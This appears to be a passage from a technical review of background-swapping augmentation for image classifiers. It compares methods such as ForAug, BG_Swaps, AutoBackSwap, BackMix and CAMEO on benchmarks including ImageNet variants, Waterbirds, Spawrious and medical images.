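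In most rows without ForAug, the larger transformers do worse than the smaller ones. That is a sign of overfitting, in which a network with many adjustable numbers fits its training photographs too closely. Nauen and colleagues used nearly the same settings for all sizes, and settings tuned for ViT-L might have closed some of the gap. ForAug helps the large networks most, as any source of extra variety would. The pattern is similar on smaller datasets. On the iNaturalist collection of wildlife photographs, ViT-B's accuracy rose from 56.3% to 67.9%, and on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 100,000 training pictures, ViT-S's rose from 68.3% to 77.5%.

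### Changed surroundings and changed pictures

ForAug helps more on images that differ from the training photographs. Nauen and colleagues tested the ten models on five collections of such images, and the largest gains came on ImageNet-A, a set of unedited photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong. ViT-B gained 16.0 points there, and the best gain for any network was about 19. ViT-B also gained 11.2 points on ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. These photographs still show objects against their usual backgrounds, so ignoring backgrounds helps little. The gain more likely comes from ForAug making the network better at recognising objects in general.

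Every network improved on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, embroidery and other renditions, when ForAug was added. The next table shows these gains alongside the changes in two measures that use pasted images, all in percentage points.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Centre bias | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | +2.3 | +8.1 | −2.9 | −6.9 |
| ViT-B | +3.5 | +10.3 | −6.3 | −6.5 |
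| ViT-L | +4.5 | +9.3 | −7.7 | −4.2 |
| DeiT-S | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −5.2 |
| DeiT-B | 0.0 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| DeiT-L | +3.1 | +6.5 | −3.2 | −4.1 |
| Swin-Ti | +1.8 | +4.8 | −7.2 | −1.8 |
| Swin-S | +1.2 | +5.0 | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | +0.5 | +3.2 | −7.6 | −1.4 |
| ResNet-101 | +1.0 | +4.0 | −4.8 | −1.4 |

Centre bias measures how much worse a network does when the object is away from the middle. Nauen and colleagues divide the picture into a grid of three by three cells, put a shrunken object into each cell in turn, and compute

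centre bias = 1 − (average accuracy in the eight outer cells) / (accuracy in the centre cell)

Without ForAug, the bias lies between 18% and 24%. ForAug puts objects anywhere in the picture, and the bias falls in nine of the ten networks.

The last column comes from Corner-Cases, a test by Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), which places ImageNet objects on their own infilled background or on a random one. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two. The figures here are for medium-sized objects (84 pixels, in a picture 224 pixels wide) in the centre. The gap fell in nine networks. For ViT-B it fell from 24.2 to 17.7 points, and accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 27.3% to 47.6%. The test cuts objects out by their bounding boxes, which leaves a rectangular border of the original background, so the true gaps may be larger.

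The DeiT-S results are the most informative about backgrounds. ForAug left the model's ImageNet accuracy unchanged and its centre bias nearly unchanged. But its accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 37.1% to 41.6%, while its accuracy on the objects' own backgrounds stayed at about 62%. This fits a lower reliance on backgrounds much better than a general improvement in recognition. ResNet-50 showed nearly the opposite pattern, as its centre bias fell a lot but its background gap shrank only slightly.

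The results are less favourable for the smallest objects, at 56 pixels, where the gap widened in five of the ten networks, by up to 3.5 points for Swin-S. Without ForAug, the networks classified only 10–23% of these objects correctly on random backgrounds, so their accuracy had little room to fall further. In the five networks where the gap widened, ForAug raised accuracy on both kinds of background, but somewhat more on the easy kind.

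Nauen and colleagues compare accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds in three other tests: ForAug's own images (donors from the same class against donors from all classes), IN-9 (original against random backgrounds) and CounterAnimal (animals in common against uncommon surroundings). For every transformer, they report narrower gaps with ForAug, mainly because accuracy on the unusual backgrounds rose more. The IN-9 gap is measured from Original instead of Mixed-Same, so it includes losses from the pasting itself. ForAug's own test builds its images the same way as the training set. CounterAnimal is the best evidence of the three because its photographs are unedited and come from a different source, even if part of its gap has nothing to do with backgrounds.

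The researchers then trained the networks further on five datasets with more specific classes, this time without ForAug. The largest gains were on aircraft, where accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.6% for ViT-S, from 71.7% to 79.0% for ViT-B and from 77.0% to 81.1% for Swin-Ti. This may be because different types of aircraft appear against the same skies and runways, so only details of the plane tell them apart. On photographs of 101 dishes, accuracy changed little, by −0.1 to +1.5 points. DeiT-S and DeiT-B also did better overall after the further training, although ForAug had not raised their ImageNet accuracy.

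### Background swaps without labels

Researchers had already swapped backgrounds on all of ImageNet before ForAug, but mostly to train networks without labels. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, worked with methods that show a network two altered versions, or "views", of one photograph and train it to give both nearly the same numerical summary. One of these methods, MoCo-v2, also pushes the summary away from those of other photographs. If q is the summary of the first view, k⁺ that of the second, and each k⁻ that of some other photograph, the training objective is

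−log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / ( exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ) ) ]

where τ is a constant and the sum runs over 65,536 stored summaries. The objective is small when q is much closer to k⁺ than to any of the others.

Two views of a photograph of a dog on a lawn usually both contain some of the lawn, so the network can match them by the grass alone. Without labels, nothing in the objective marks the dog as the important part, whereas a supervised network at least gets the same label for dogs on lawns, beaches and carpets. Swapping backgrounds therefore suits methods that compare views. If the first view shows the dog on a beach and the second shows it in a forest, they have only the dog in common, and the network has to use the dog to match them.

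Ryali and colleagues tried three versions, each applied to only a fraction of the views, usually 10–30%. The first replaces the background with a uniform grey. The second replaces it with a background from another photograph, tiled over the hole as in IN-9. The third, which they call BG_Swaps, does the same and adds a deliberately misleading picture to the ones that the network must push away. With m_q as the mask of the first view and r as a random photograph, that picture is

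m_q·r + (1 − m_q)·q

The swapped image keeps the first view's beach and fills the dog's outline with pixels from another photograph. A network that matches pictures by their beaches will score it as very similar to the first view, and the objective then penalises the network.

They tested the trained networks by freezing them and fitting a linear classifier with ImageNet's labels. MoCo-v2's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 69.1% with grey backgrounds and to 69.5% with BG_Swaps. With slightly better masks, they added the parts of BG_Swaps one at a time. Random backgrounds gave 68.3% in the first view alone, 68.2% in the second view alone, and 69.1% in both. Adding the misleading picture as well raised accuracy to 69.7%. BYOL and SwAV, two methods that don't push other photographs away and so can't use that picture, gained 1.2 points each from random backgrounds. The gains were larger when labels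 were scarce. With labels for only 1% of the training images, BG_Swaps raised MoCo-v2's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.0%.

A control experiment helps explain why grey backgrounds work nearly as well as real ones. When Ryali and colleagues put grey backgrounds only into the first view, accuracy was 67.8%, almost the same as without them. The benefit appears when the other photographs can have grey backgrounds too, because the network then cannot use the background to tell them from the first view. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from making the background useless for the comparison, which removing the scenery alone does not do.

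The effect is much larger on IN-9. All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s, and the supervised one had ordinary training with labels.

| Network | Original | Only-FG | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| MoCo-v2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 81.8 | 70.7 | 11.1 |
| MoCo-v2, grey backgrounds | 93.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 76.3 | 7.7 |
| MoCo-v2, BG_Swaps | 94.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 3.8 |
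| BYOL | 94.9 | 83.5 | 86.2 | 79.6 | 6.6 |
| BYOL, random backgrounds | 96.0 | 87.7 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 4.6 |
| SwAV | 94.1 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 71.3 | 10.9 |
| SwAV, random backgrounds | 94.9 | 84.3 | 86.3 | 77.0 | 9.3 |

BG_Swaps raised MoCo-v2's accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 13.4 points and cut its BG-Gap by about two thirds, while accuracy on Original photographs rose by 1.5 points. Part of the Mixed-Rand gain could come from practice with tiled backgrounds, which IN-9 also uses. But the network trained on swapped images had no training on plain backgrounds, and it still beat the network trained on grey backgrounds by 4.2 points on objects against black. Training MoCo-v2 for longer reduces the gap much less than swapping does. After 800 passes through the data instead of 220, its BG-Gap without background changes was still 10.0 points.

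BG_Swaps also works with poor masks. Ryali and colleagues made their masks with a detector trained without human annotation, and a supervised detector gave almost the same results. When they replaced the object's outline with a plain box, MoCo-v2's gain from BG_Swaps fell from 2.0 points to 1.0, while its gain from grey backgrounds fell from 1.6 points to 0.1.

### How much of ForAug's gain comes from the swap

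Ryali and colleagues also tried grey and random backgrounds in ordinary supervised training, and their ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. It scored 76.4% without background changes, between 76.4% and 76.6% with random backgrounds in 10–30% of the images, and 76.0% with half the images altered. Training for 300 passes instead of 90 made no difference. Because this version of the swap keeps the object's position and size, it comes close to testing the swap alone at full scale. The networks may still have relied less on backgrounds, since that reliance can fall without any change in accuracy on ordinary photographs, as it did for DeiT-S in the ForAug experiments.

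They suggest that background changes improve ordinary accuracy mainly when training compares pictures with each other. As evidence, they cite RotNet, which trains a network without labels by having it predict how far a picture has been rotated. RotNet doesn't compare pictures, and background changes didn't improve its accuracy either (36.1% without them, at most 36.1% with them).

ForAug seems to contradict this, since it raised the accuracy of supervised networks by up to 6 points. But the largest gains came in transformers, which have less built-in structure than convolutional networks for recognising an object wherever it appears, and so have to learn this from their training images. ForAug moves and resizes every object it pastes. It added only 0.5 points for ResNet-50, the one architecture in both studies. In Nauen and colleagues' ablations, ViT-S gained 1.6 of its 2.3 points even when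 the donor backgrounds came from the object's own class. Much of ForAug's gain on ordinary photographs therefore probably comes from the variety in size, position and scenery, with a smaller part from breaking the link between class and background. The lower reliance on backgrounds is better evidence for the swap, since it appears even in DeiT-S.

The gains on ImageNet-A need similar caution. The dataset contains photographs chosen because one particular ResNet-50 misclassified them, so that network scores 0% on them. When Ryali and colleagues removed the backgrounds, the same network scored 2.8%. Masks on such difficult photographs are unreliable, so the true effect of the backgrounds may be larger. Still, a network seems unlikely to gain 16 points on these photographs just by ignoring their backgrounds.

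*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* found that some concept embeddings improved when fitted on random backgrounds. For these, one random background per training picture was enough, and using 4, 8 or 32 gave no further gain. Embeddings fitted on unaltered photographs did worse on road scenes for most concepts, including animals such as the red fox.

Training with changed backgrounds assumes that the object is what matters. Ryali and colleagues tested their label-free networks on Places-205, whose labels name scenes, and every network trained with background changes did worse. MoCo-v2 fell from 28.7% to 25.8% with BG_Swaps, BYOL from 44.5% to 42.1% with random backgrounds and to 40.0% with grey ones, and SwAV from 49.6% to 48.1% with either kind of background. To address this, they propose a network with a shared body and two outputs, only one of which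 is trained to ignore backgrounds.

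## Trials in which the background misleads at test time

Researchers test how much relying on backgrounds can hurt a classifier by building datasets in which the background usually matches the class during training but often contradicts it at test time. In the hardest of these datasets, no training image has a contradictory background, and this is where training on background-swapped images has its clearest advantage over other remedies.

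### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The best-known collection is Waterbirds, which dates from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Each image shows a bird pasted onto a land or water scene, and the classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of scene make four groups, with these numbers of training images:

| | On land | On water |
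|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The scene matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, so a classifier that looked only at the scene would score 95% on images mixed in these proportions. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, would be 0%. The test set has 5,794 images and, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a different balance of groups from the training set, so average accuracy on it also falls when a classifier relies on scenes, though less sharply than worst-group accuracy.

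### How AutoBackSwap makes its training images

Roder and Schweighofer call their method AutoBackSwap. For Waterbirds, one annotator laid a grid of 16 by 16 patches over 287 training images and marked the patches that contained part of the bird. This took a little over four hours, or about 50 seconds per image. A small network, the detector, learned from these images to estimate how likely a patch is to contain part of a bird, and then did this for the whole training set.

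The researchers apply two thresholds to the detector's estimates. They use a strict threshold to select patches for the bird cutout, so that it includes little of the original background. They use a lenient one to select patches to remove from the scene, because a leftover wing could lead the infilling network to generate a new bird around it. Patches that fall between the thresholds appear in neither the cutout nor the infilled scene.

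During training, the program rotates, resizes and shifts a cutout and pastes it onto an infilled background. To choose the background, it picks one of the two classes with equal probability and then draws from that class's photographs. About 77% of the training birds are landbirds, so drawing from all photographs would produce mostly land backgrounds. Picking the class first makes each kind of bird appear on land and on water about equally often. Nobody has to label the scenes, because class and scene are closely linked in the original images. The classifier, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, is then trained only on swapped images.

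### Results with and without the rare groups

Roder and Schweighofer trained every method twice, once on all four groups and once without the 240 birds in unusual places. They compared AutoBackSwap with several other remedies. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains the last layer, here on a set of images with equally large groups. AFR also refits the last layer, but gives more weight to images that the first network misclassified. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group has the highest error, and CORAL pushes the network's features for land and water scenes towards the same statistics. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

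| Method | Worst group, rare groups included | Average, rare groups included | Worst group, rare groups removed | Average, rare groups removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 94.3 | 15.1 | 60.1 |
| AFR | 78.6 | 88.5 | 22.2 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 94.8 | 27.6 | 65.3 |
| CORAL | 78.4 | 93.6 | 22.0 | 65.0 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7 | 95.7 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
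| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |

Removing 5% of the training images lowers worst-group accuracy by more than 40 points with ordinary training. With AutoBackSwap the drop is less than one point, because the method generates its own images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

When the rare groups are present, AutoBackSwap leads DFR by only 2.3 points, and its average accuracy is slightly below that of Chang and colleagues' method. The choice between AutoBackSwap and DFR therefore depends mostly on which labels are easier to get. DFR requires images with known scenes, including enough birds in the wrong scenes, while AutoBackSwap requires an afternoon of marking patches.

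When the training set has no rare groups, the only other method that still performs well is Chang and colleagues', which also changes the images. It scored 13 points lower than AutoBackSwap, even though it had exact outlines for every bird and AutoBackSwap had coarse labels for only 287. One likely reason is that it keeps the original photographs in training, all of which show birds against matching backgrounds in this setting.

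The gap is wider with a vision transformer in place of the ResNet-50. Without the rare groups, AutoBackSwap reaches 89.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 45.5% for Chang and colleagues' method and 21.4% for ordinary training. But Roder and Schweighofer didn't retune the methods for the transformer, so unsuitable settings may have lowered the accuracy of some of the other methods.

They tuned all the methods by hand on the full version of Waterbirds, looking at both average and worst-group accuracy on held-out images, then reused those settings when they removed the rare groups. Someone who had no pictures of birds in unusual places couldn't do this, so the figures without the rare groups are somewhat optimistic for every method in the table.

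Without the rare groups, adding stronger general-purpose augmentation (MixUp, CutMix and colour changes) to ordinary training lowered worst-group accuracy to 15.9%, less than half the figure for ordinary training alone. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that these augmentations strengthen the reliance on backgrounds, but they haven't tested this.

### Why reweighting needs rare groups

DFR, AFR and Group DRO all work by making some training images count for more than others. If L_g is the average loss on group g and w_g the weight of that group, such a method minimises

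Σ_g w_g · L_g

with weights that favour the groups where the network does badly. When all four groups have equal weight, each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. A classifier that looks only at the scene is then wrong on half of the weighted images, and it can reduce its loss a great deal by learning to look at the bird.

Without the rare groups, the sum has only two terms, one for landbirds on land and one for waterbirds on water. A classifier that uses only the background can bring both terms to zero, and so can one that uses only the bird. Reweighting the terms can't change this, because the two rules agree on every remaining image. The network will then tend to learn whichever rule is easier, often the one that uses the background.

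CORAL fails for a related reason. When every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, making the features of land and water scenes alike also makes the features of landbirds and waterbirds alike, which removes the information the classifier needs to tell the birds apart.

The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without the rare groups could still tell the birds apart on grey backgrounds, so a network trained this way may well already contain the features that DFR needs. DFR's 15.1% therefore probably comes from having no images that show which features are reliable. If someone later collects a modest number of images of birds in unusual places, DFR could still correct such a network without any background swapping.

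### Generated dogs and vehicles

The Spawrious dataset shows four breeds of dog (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six settings, such as desert, snow and beach. An image generator made each dog and its background together, so the test images have no cut edges. The dataset has two designs, each with three levels of difficulty.

In the one-to-one design, 90% of each breed's training images show a background specific to that breed, and the rest show a background shared by all four breeds. The test gives each breed a different background from the one it had in training. In the many-to-many design, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another pair, and the test swaps the pairs. A classifier that uses only the background can narrow the choice to two breeds in training, but in the test it always chooses one of the wrong two.

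For the detector, Roder and Schweighofer derived coarse labels for 400 images from the masks of SAM3, a large general-purpose segmentation model. They gave Chang and colleagues' method the SAM3 masks for the whole training set. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. CLIP was not trained on Spawrious.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Chang and colleagues' method | AutoBackSwap | CLIP |
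|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 79.6 |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5 | 54.9 | 70.4 | 72.5 | 90.3 |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7 | 80.1 | 74.9 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7 | 47.3 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 87.2 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3 | 47.1 | 66.7 | 64.3 | 79.9 |

Swapping doesn't help on the easiest one-to-one task. Ordinary training already gets 89.1% there, which suggests that the shared setting was enough to teach the network to rely on the dog. On the other five tasks, AutoBackSwap beats ordinary training by 10 to 38 points.

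AutoBackSwap's lead over Chang and colleagues' method on Waterbirds doesn't carry over to these six tasks. The two methods' averages differ by less than a point, and AutoBackSwap is behind on the hardest many-to-many task, with results that vary widely between runs. Keeping the original images and penalising the network for recognising empty scenes therefore seems to work about as well here as training on swapped images alone.

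The results for Group DRO fit the account of reweighting. It beats ordinary training on all three one-to-one tasks, where images with the shared background break the link between class and background, but does worse on all three many-to-many tasks, where no images break that link.

CLIP beats every trained method on three of the six tasks, by as much as 18 points. Roder and Schweighofer think its training data contained many pictures of dogs, with breeds not strongly tied to particular settings. On Waterbirds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy is only 31.5%. This could be because it relies on the background, or because captions rarely call a bird a "landbird" or "waterbird". Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, reaches 70.6% on Waterbirds when the question tells it to ignore the background, and does much worse without that instruction.

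Roder and Schweighofer also built their own dataset, Spurious Vehicles, with the many-to-many design. Its 4,096 generated images, half of them for testing, show sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes. Over three runs, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 9.5%, and none of the reweighting methods did better. Chang and colleagues' method reached 87.5% and AutoBackSwap 87.2%. With exact masks instead of the detector's, AutoBackSwap reached 90.1%. Better outlines may therefore raise accuracy by a few points, but the difference was about as large as the variation between runs.

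### Swapping against a penalty on background evidence

A different remedy leaves the images alone and changes what the network is rewarded for. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, use the fact that many convolutional networks build the score for each class by adding up contributions from the cells of a coarse grid, usually 7 by 7, laid over the picture. Write c_ij(k) for the amount by which cell (i, j) favours the true class over class k. The ordinary loss for one image is then

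log Σ_k exp( −Σ_ij c_ij(k) )

which falls whenever any cell, on the bird or on the water, favours the true class more strongly. In the cells that a mask marks as background, Setpal and Liu replace −c_ij(k) with +|c_ij(k)|. Evidence from these cells now raises the loss whichever class it favours, so the network does best when they contribute nothing. It needs masks during training but not afterwards.

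They also tested swapped training, alone and combined with their loss. For each training image, they added one copy with the object on a background from another class. The table gives average percent accuracy over three runs for ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. Waterbirds-100 is the version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has a matching scene, and its row covers only test birds in mismatched scenes.

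| Test images | Ordinary training | Swapped copies added | Setpal and Liu's loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-100 | 41.7 | 90.6 | 73.3 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet, unaltered | 82.9 | 80.4 | 81.9 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-BG | 74.8 | 72.8 | 75.8 | 73.8 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, easy | 90.9 | 79.7 | 95.6 | 94.4 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, medium | 79.5 | 49.2 | 91.3 | 88.0 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, hard | 81.5 | 43.0 | 87.5 | 77.0 |

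On Waterbirds, swapping beats the new loss by 17 points, possibly because the loss acts on the last layer, which, as with late masking, is too late to remove all of the scene's influence. Training on the birds alone, with everything else masked out, was worse than either method. Setpal and Liu got only 61.7% accuracy on mismatched scenes this way.

On Spawrious, by contrast, swapping does serious harm. This contradicts Roder and Schweighofer, whose swapped training raised average accuracy on the same three tasks, including from 74.9% to 85.7% on the hardest.

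The two recipes differ in ways that could matter. Setpal and Liu keep the original images and always take the new background from another class. With two classes, each bird appears once on its own kind of scene and once on the other, so the backgrounds are perfectly balanced. With four breeds in two pairs, they remain unbalanced. A third of a bulldog's swapped copies get their background from the breed that shares its settings, so if the classes are equally large, two thirds of all bulldog images still show bulldog settings. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, about half of the training images keep their own background and the other half almost never get a matching one, so the scene remains a strong clue.

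This arithmetic explains why their swap might help little on Spawrious, but not why it would make the network do far worse than no swap. The pasting may be the cause. Setpal and Liu don't mention infilling the donor backgrounds, and a hole or a leftover piece of the other dog would be a cue for the wrong breed. The test images have no such flaws, so a network could also learn one rule for pasted images and another for unedited ones. Neither team has tried the other's method, so the cause is still unknown.

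### Text around heart ultrasound images

The misleading links in Waterbirds, Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles were created deliberately, so researchers know exactly which cue to remove and can measure large, clean effects. However, the size of those effects depends on how strong a link they chose to create. Swapped training images also share editing artefacts, such as cut edges, with pasted test images like those of Waterbirds, which may exaggerate the benefit of swapped training there. In medical scans, by contrast, the misleading links arise in the clinic, and the test can use unedited images from other hospitals.

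*BackMix* (Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier to recognise which of four standard views of the heart an ultrasound frame shows. The scan fills a triangle or trapezoid, called the sector, and the area around it is black with text and measurements on top. The text varies with the make of scanner, its software and the operator. If some views appear more often with particular text, a network can identify the view from the text without using the image of the heart.

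The sector is therefore the foreground, and everything outside it is the background. BackMix pastes the sector of one training frame onto the background of another. The hole left by removing a sector is easy to fill because it can be black. Bransby and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on 14,569 frames from a hospital in Boston. They tested it on 1,815 other frames from that hospital and 2,565 frames from an international study of healthy volunteers at 18 sites. The figures are percent accuracy, averaged over three runs.

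| Background during training | Same hospital | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.7 | 88.7 |
| Black | 96.2 | 89.8 |
| Random noise | 95.5 | 89.3 |
| Own pixels, shuffled | 96.6 | 89.9 |
| From another frame (BackMix) | 96.9 | 92.4 |

BackMix lowers the score by 0.8 points at the hospital where the training data came from, but removes about a third of the errors elsewhere. Covering the area around the sector with black, noise or shuffled pixels during training raises the score by only about a point. Bransby and colleagues attribute this to the changed appearance, since the test frames still have text around the sector and only BackMix's altered backgrounds look like that.

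Heatmaps fit this explanation, since the share of the network's evidence inside the sector rises from 79.5% to 85.6% on the other sites' frames. However, the room to improve accuracy was limited. Even with BackMix, the network does 4.5 points worse at other sites than in Boston, and differences in the patients and the scans themselves probably account for much of this gap.

BackMix also works with few masks. Bransby and colleagues supplied masks for only a fraction of the training frames and left the others unaltered. Accuracy at other sites was 90.8% with 5% of the masks and 90.3% with 1%, about 146 frames. Repeating the 5% experiment with different frames changed accuracy by about half a point, so the difference between these two results could be due to which frames had masks.

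Multiplying the loss on each swapped frame by 1 + λ(1 − f) and on each unaltered frame by 1 − λf makes the few swapped frames count for more while keeping the average weight at 1. With 5% of frames swapped (f = 0.05) and λ = 1, a swapped frame counts about twice as much as an unaltered one (1.95 against 0.95). This raised accuracy to 91.4%, recovering about three quarters of the gain from having masks for every frame.

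### The skin around a lesion

In photographs of moles and other skin lesions, the background is the healthy skin and anything the camera or clinician adds. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) lists three misleading cues. One diagnosis may be more common in photographs of lighter skin. The instrument darkens the corners of the picture differently in different clinics. Clinicians tend to place a ruler beside lesions that worry them, so a ruler can suggest cancer.

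CAMEO creates training images by keeping the lesion and repainting the skin around it in one of six tones, from very light to deep brown, with faint noise and shading so that it resembles skin. Attia and Mukherjee take the lesion mask from the classifier itself instead of drawing outlines. They compute heatmaps of the pixels that most affect its output, blank out the corner where the ruler usually lies, and keep the strongest region.

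They also add faint noise to each photograph to check whether the heatmap changes. It does for about a quarter of the photographs, and these get two repainted copies instead of one, with a wider range of tones. The resulting masks are rough. Their overlap with dermatologists' outlines, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, averages 0.42, while a simple method that separates dark pixels from light ones reaches 0.55.

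The task is to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions. The training set has 774 photographs of each kind from HAM10000, a public collection of mostly light-skinned patients, and the test set has 171 of each. Over five runs, accuracy on the ordinary test photographs was 82.7% without repainting and 83.6% with it. On copies of the same photographs with the surrounding skin replaced, accuracy was 74.5% without repainting and 81.5% with it. In a separate test, Attia and Mukherjee placed each of 150 lesions on six skin tones. The diagnosis changed with skin tone in 19.8% of cases for the classifier with ordinary training and in 5.4% for CAMEO.

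An early version of CAMEO repainted the skin in a single flat colour. It scored 78.7% on the ordinary photographs but only 56.4% on those with replaced skin, where chance is 50%. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that the flat colour gave the network a new shortcut. That is plausible, but other things also changed between versions. The next version added texture but also started from an already trained classifier, and only the final one repainted both classes in the same way. If flat skin appeared mainly behind melanomas in the early version, the network could have learned to associate flat skin with melanoma.

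Realism matters less than this result suggests, apparently because unrealistic backgrounds also break the link between skin and diagnosis. In a control, the researchers replaced the skin with random backgrounds that didn't imitate human skin tones. Accuracy on the photographs with replaced skin was 81.6%, against 81.0% for CAMEO's realistic tones, a difference well within chance.

The evidence that CAMEO makes diagnosis fairer for real patients with darker skin is weak. On 100 photographs of such patients from a public archive, ordinary training on the balanced set got 64% right and CAMEO got 66%, a difference of two photographs. On the 63 that most resembled the training data, CAMEO was slightly worse, at 79.4% against 81.0%. A classifier trained on all 6,998 available photographs, without balancing the classes or repainting anything, got 82% of the full 100 right. CAMEO makes a diagnosis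 less sensitive to the painted skin around a lesion, but lesions themselves can look different on dark skin, and repainting the surroundings doesn't teach a network what they look like.

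## Which steps of the swap matter

A background swap involves choosing how tightly to cut out the object, how to fill the hole in the donor picture, which donor to use, where and at what size to paste the object, and how many ordinary photographs to keep in training. Nauen and colleagues and Roder and Schweighofer both varied these choices one at a time. Nauen and colleagues mostly report accuracy on ordinary photographs for vision transformers trained from scratch, while Roder and Schweighofer report worst-group and average accuracy on Waterbirds for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. A choice that matters in one setting can make little difference in the other.

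### From plain copy-and-paste to ForAug

Copying objects from one picture into another began as a training aid for object detection, where a picture can hold many labelled objects and an extra one does no harm. To measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when training images contain two objects but have only one label, Nauen and colleagues pasted cutouts onto unaltered ImageNet photographs and trained a ViT-S on them. They then added the other parts of ForAug step by step. The figures are accuracies on ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs, in percent, and gains in percentage points.

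| Training images | Accuracy or gain |
|---|---|
| Object pasted onto an unaltered photograph | 31.3 |
| Varying the size of the pasted object | +11.4 |
| Infilled backgrounds in place of unaltered photographs | +25.7 |
| Mixing in original photographs on a schedule | +12.5 |
| Blurring the edges of the cutout | +0.1 |
| Other small changes, together | +0.4 |
| Full ForAug | 81.4 |
| Ordinary training, with no pasting | 79.1 |

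Plain copy-and-paste scores 47.8 points below ordinary training, and the full method scores 2.3 points above it. The later steps therefore add 50.1 points, but most of that gain only makes up for the loss from copy-and-paste.

The gain from each step also depends on the order of the steps, because it includes only what that step added to the earlier ones. Accuracy was 68.7% just before Nauen and colleagues mixed in the original photographs. If they had mixed them in at the start, the network would probably have scored close to 79% before any other change, since it would have seen plenty of ordinary photographs. The infilled backgrounds could then have added only a few points instead of 25.7. Testing each step separately therefore gives a better idea of how much it contributes.

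### How tightly to cut

ForAug's masks come from an automatic segmentation model. Nauen and colleagues compared them with the boxes that annotators drew on ImageNet's validation photographs and found that 91.0% of the masked area lies inside those boxes. They also drew a box around each mask and compared it with the annotators' box. The area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together, averages 76.1%. If the mask's box contained the annotators' box, it would have to be about 31% larger to give that figure.

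Neither number measures how well a mask follows the object's outline. A mask that filled the whole box, including the background, would score 100% on both. A perfect outline of a person wearing a fur hat scores badly when the annotators boxed only the hat.

The segmentation model's prompt affects accuracy. On TinyImageNet, adding a broader category to the class name in the prompt raised accuracy from 71.2% to 72.9% for ViT-S and from 65.5% to 66.4% for ViT-Ti, an even smaller transformer.

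Nauen and colleagues also deliberately shrank and enlarged their masks. Masks that were too large did little harm, while masks that cut into the object did much more. Roder and Schweighofer found the same on Waterbirds, which comes with exact outlines of every bird. They used these to make three sets of coarse labels for the 287 pictures that train AutoBackSwap's detector:

- In the tight set, a patch counts as bird only if the bird fills it completely.
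- In the loose set, a single pixel of bird is enough.
- In the middle set, the bird has to cover at least a quarter of the patch, which is close to what their human annotator had done.

Compared with the middle set, the loose labels lowered worst-group accuracy slightly. The tight labels lowered average accuracy a good deal and worst-group accuracy even more.

A likely reason is that tight labels teach the detector to leave out wings, tails and beaks. The cutouts then show incomplete birds, and the missing parts stay behind in the donor scenes, where they can spoil the infilling. Loose labels leave a rim of the old scene around each bird. In Waterbirds that rim nearly always matches the class, so a network could use it as a clue, but it is a much smaller clue than a whole lake or forest.

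Patch size matters for the same reason, since coarse patches can't follow the outline of a wing. On the version of Waterbirds without rare groups, Roder and Schweighofer varied the grid and the number of labelled pictures. Grids of 8 by 8 or 4 by 4 patches lowered worst-group accuracy substantially, however many pictures they labelled. Grids finer than their usual 16 by 16 helped a little, and only with enough labelled pictures, because small patches are harder for the detector to predict. Average accuracy barely changed except with very coarse grids and very few pictures.

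Roder and Schweighofer set the detector's two thresholds, one for the cutout and one for the hole, by looking at sample images. When they instead chose the thresholds automatically, to meet target error rates on labelled images held out from the detector's training, the results on Waterbirds were nearly identical.

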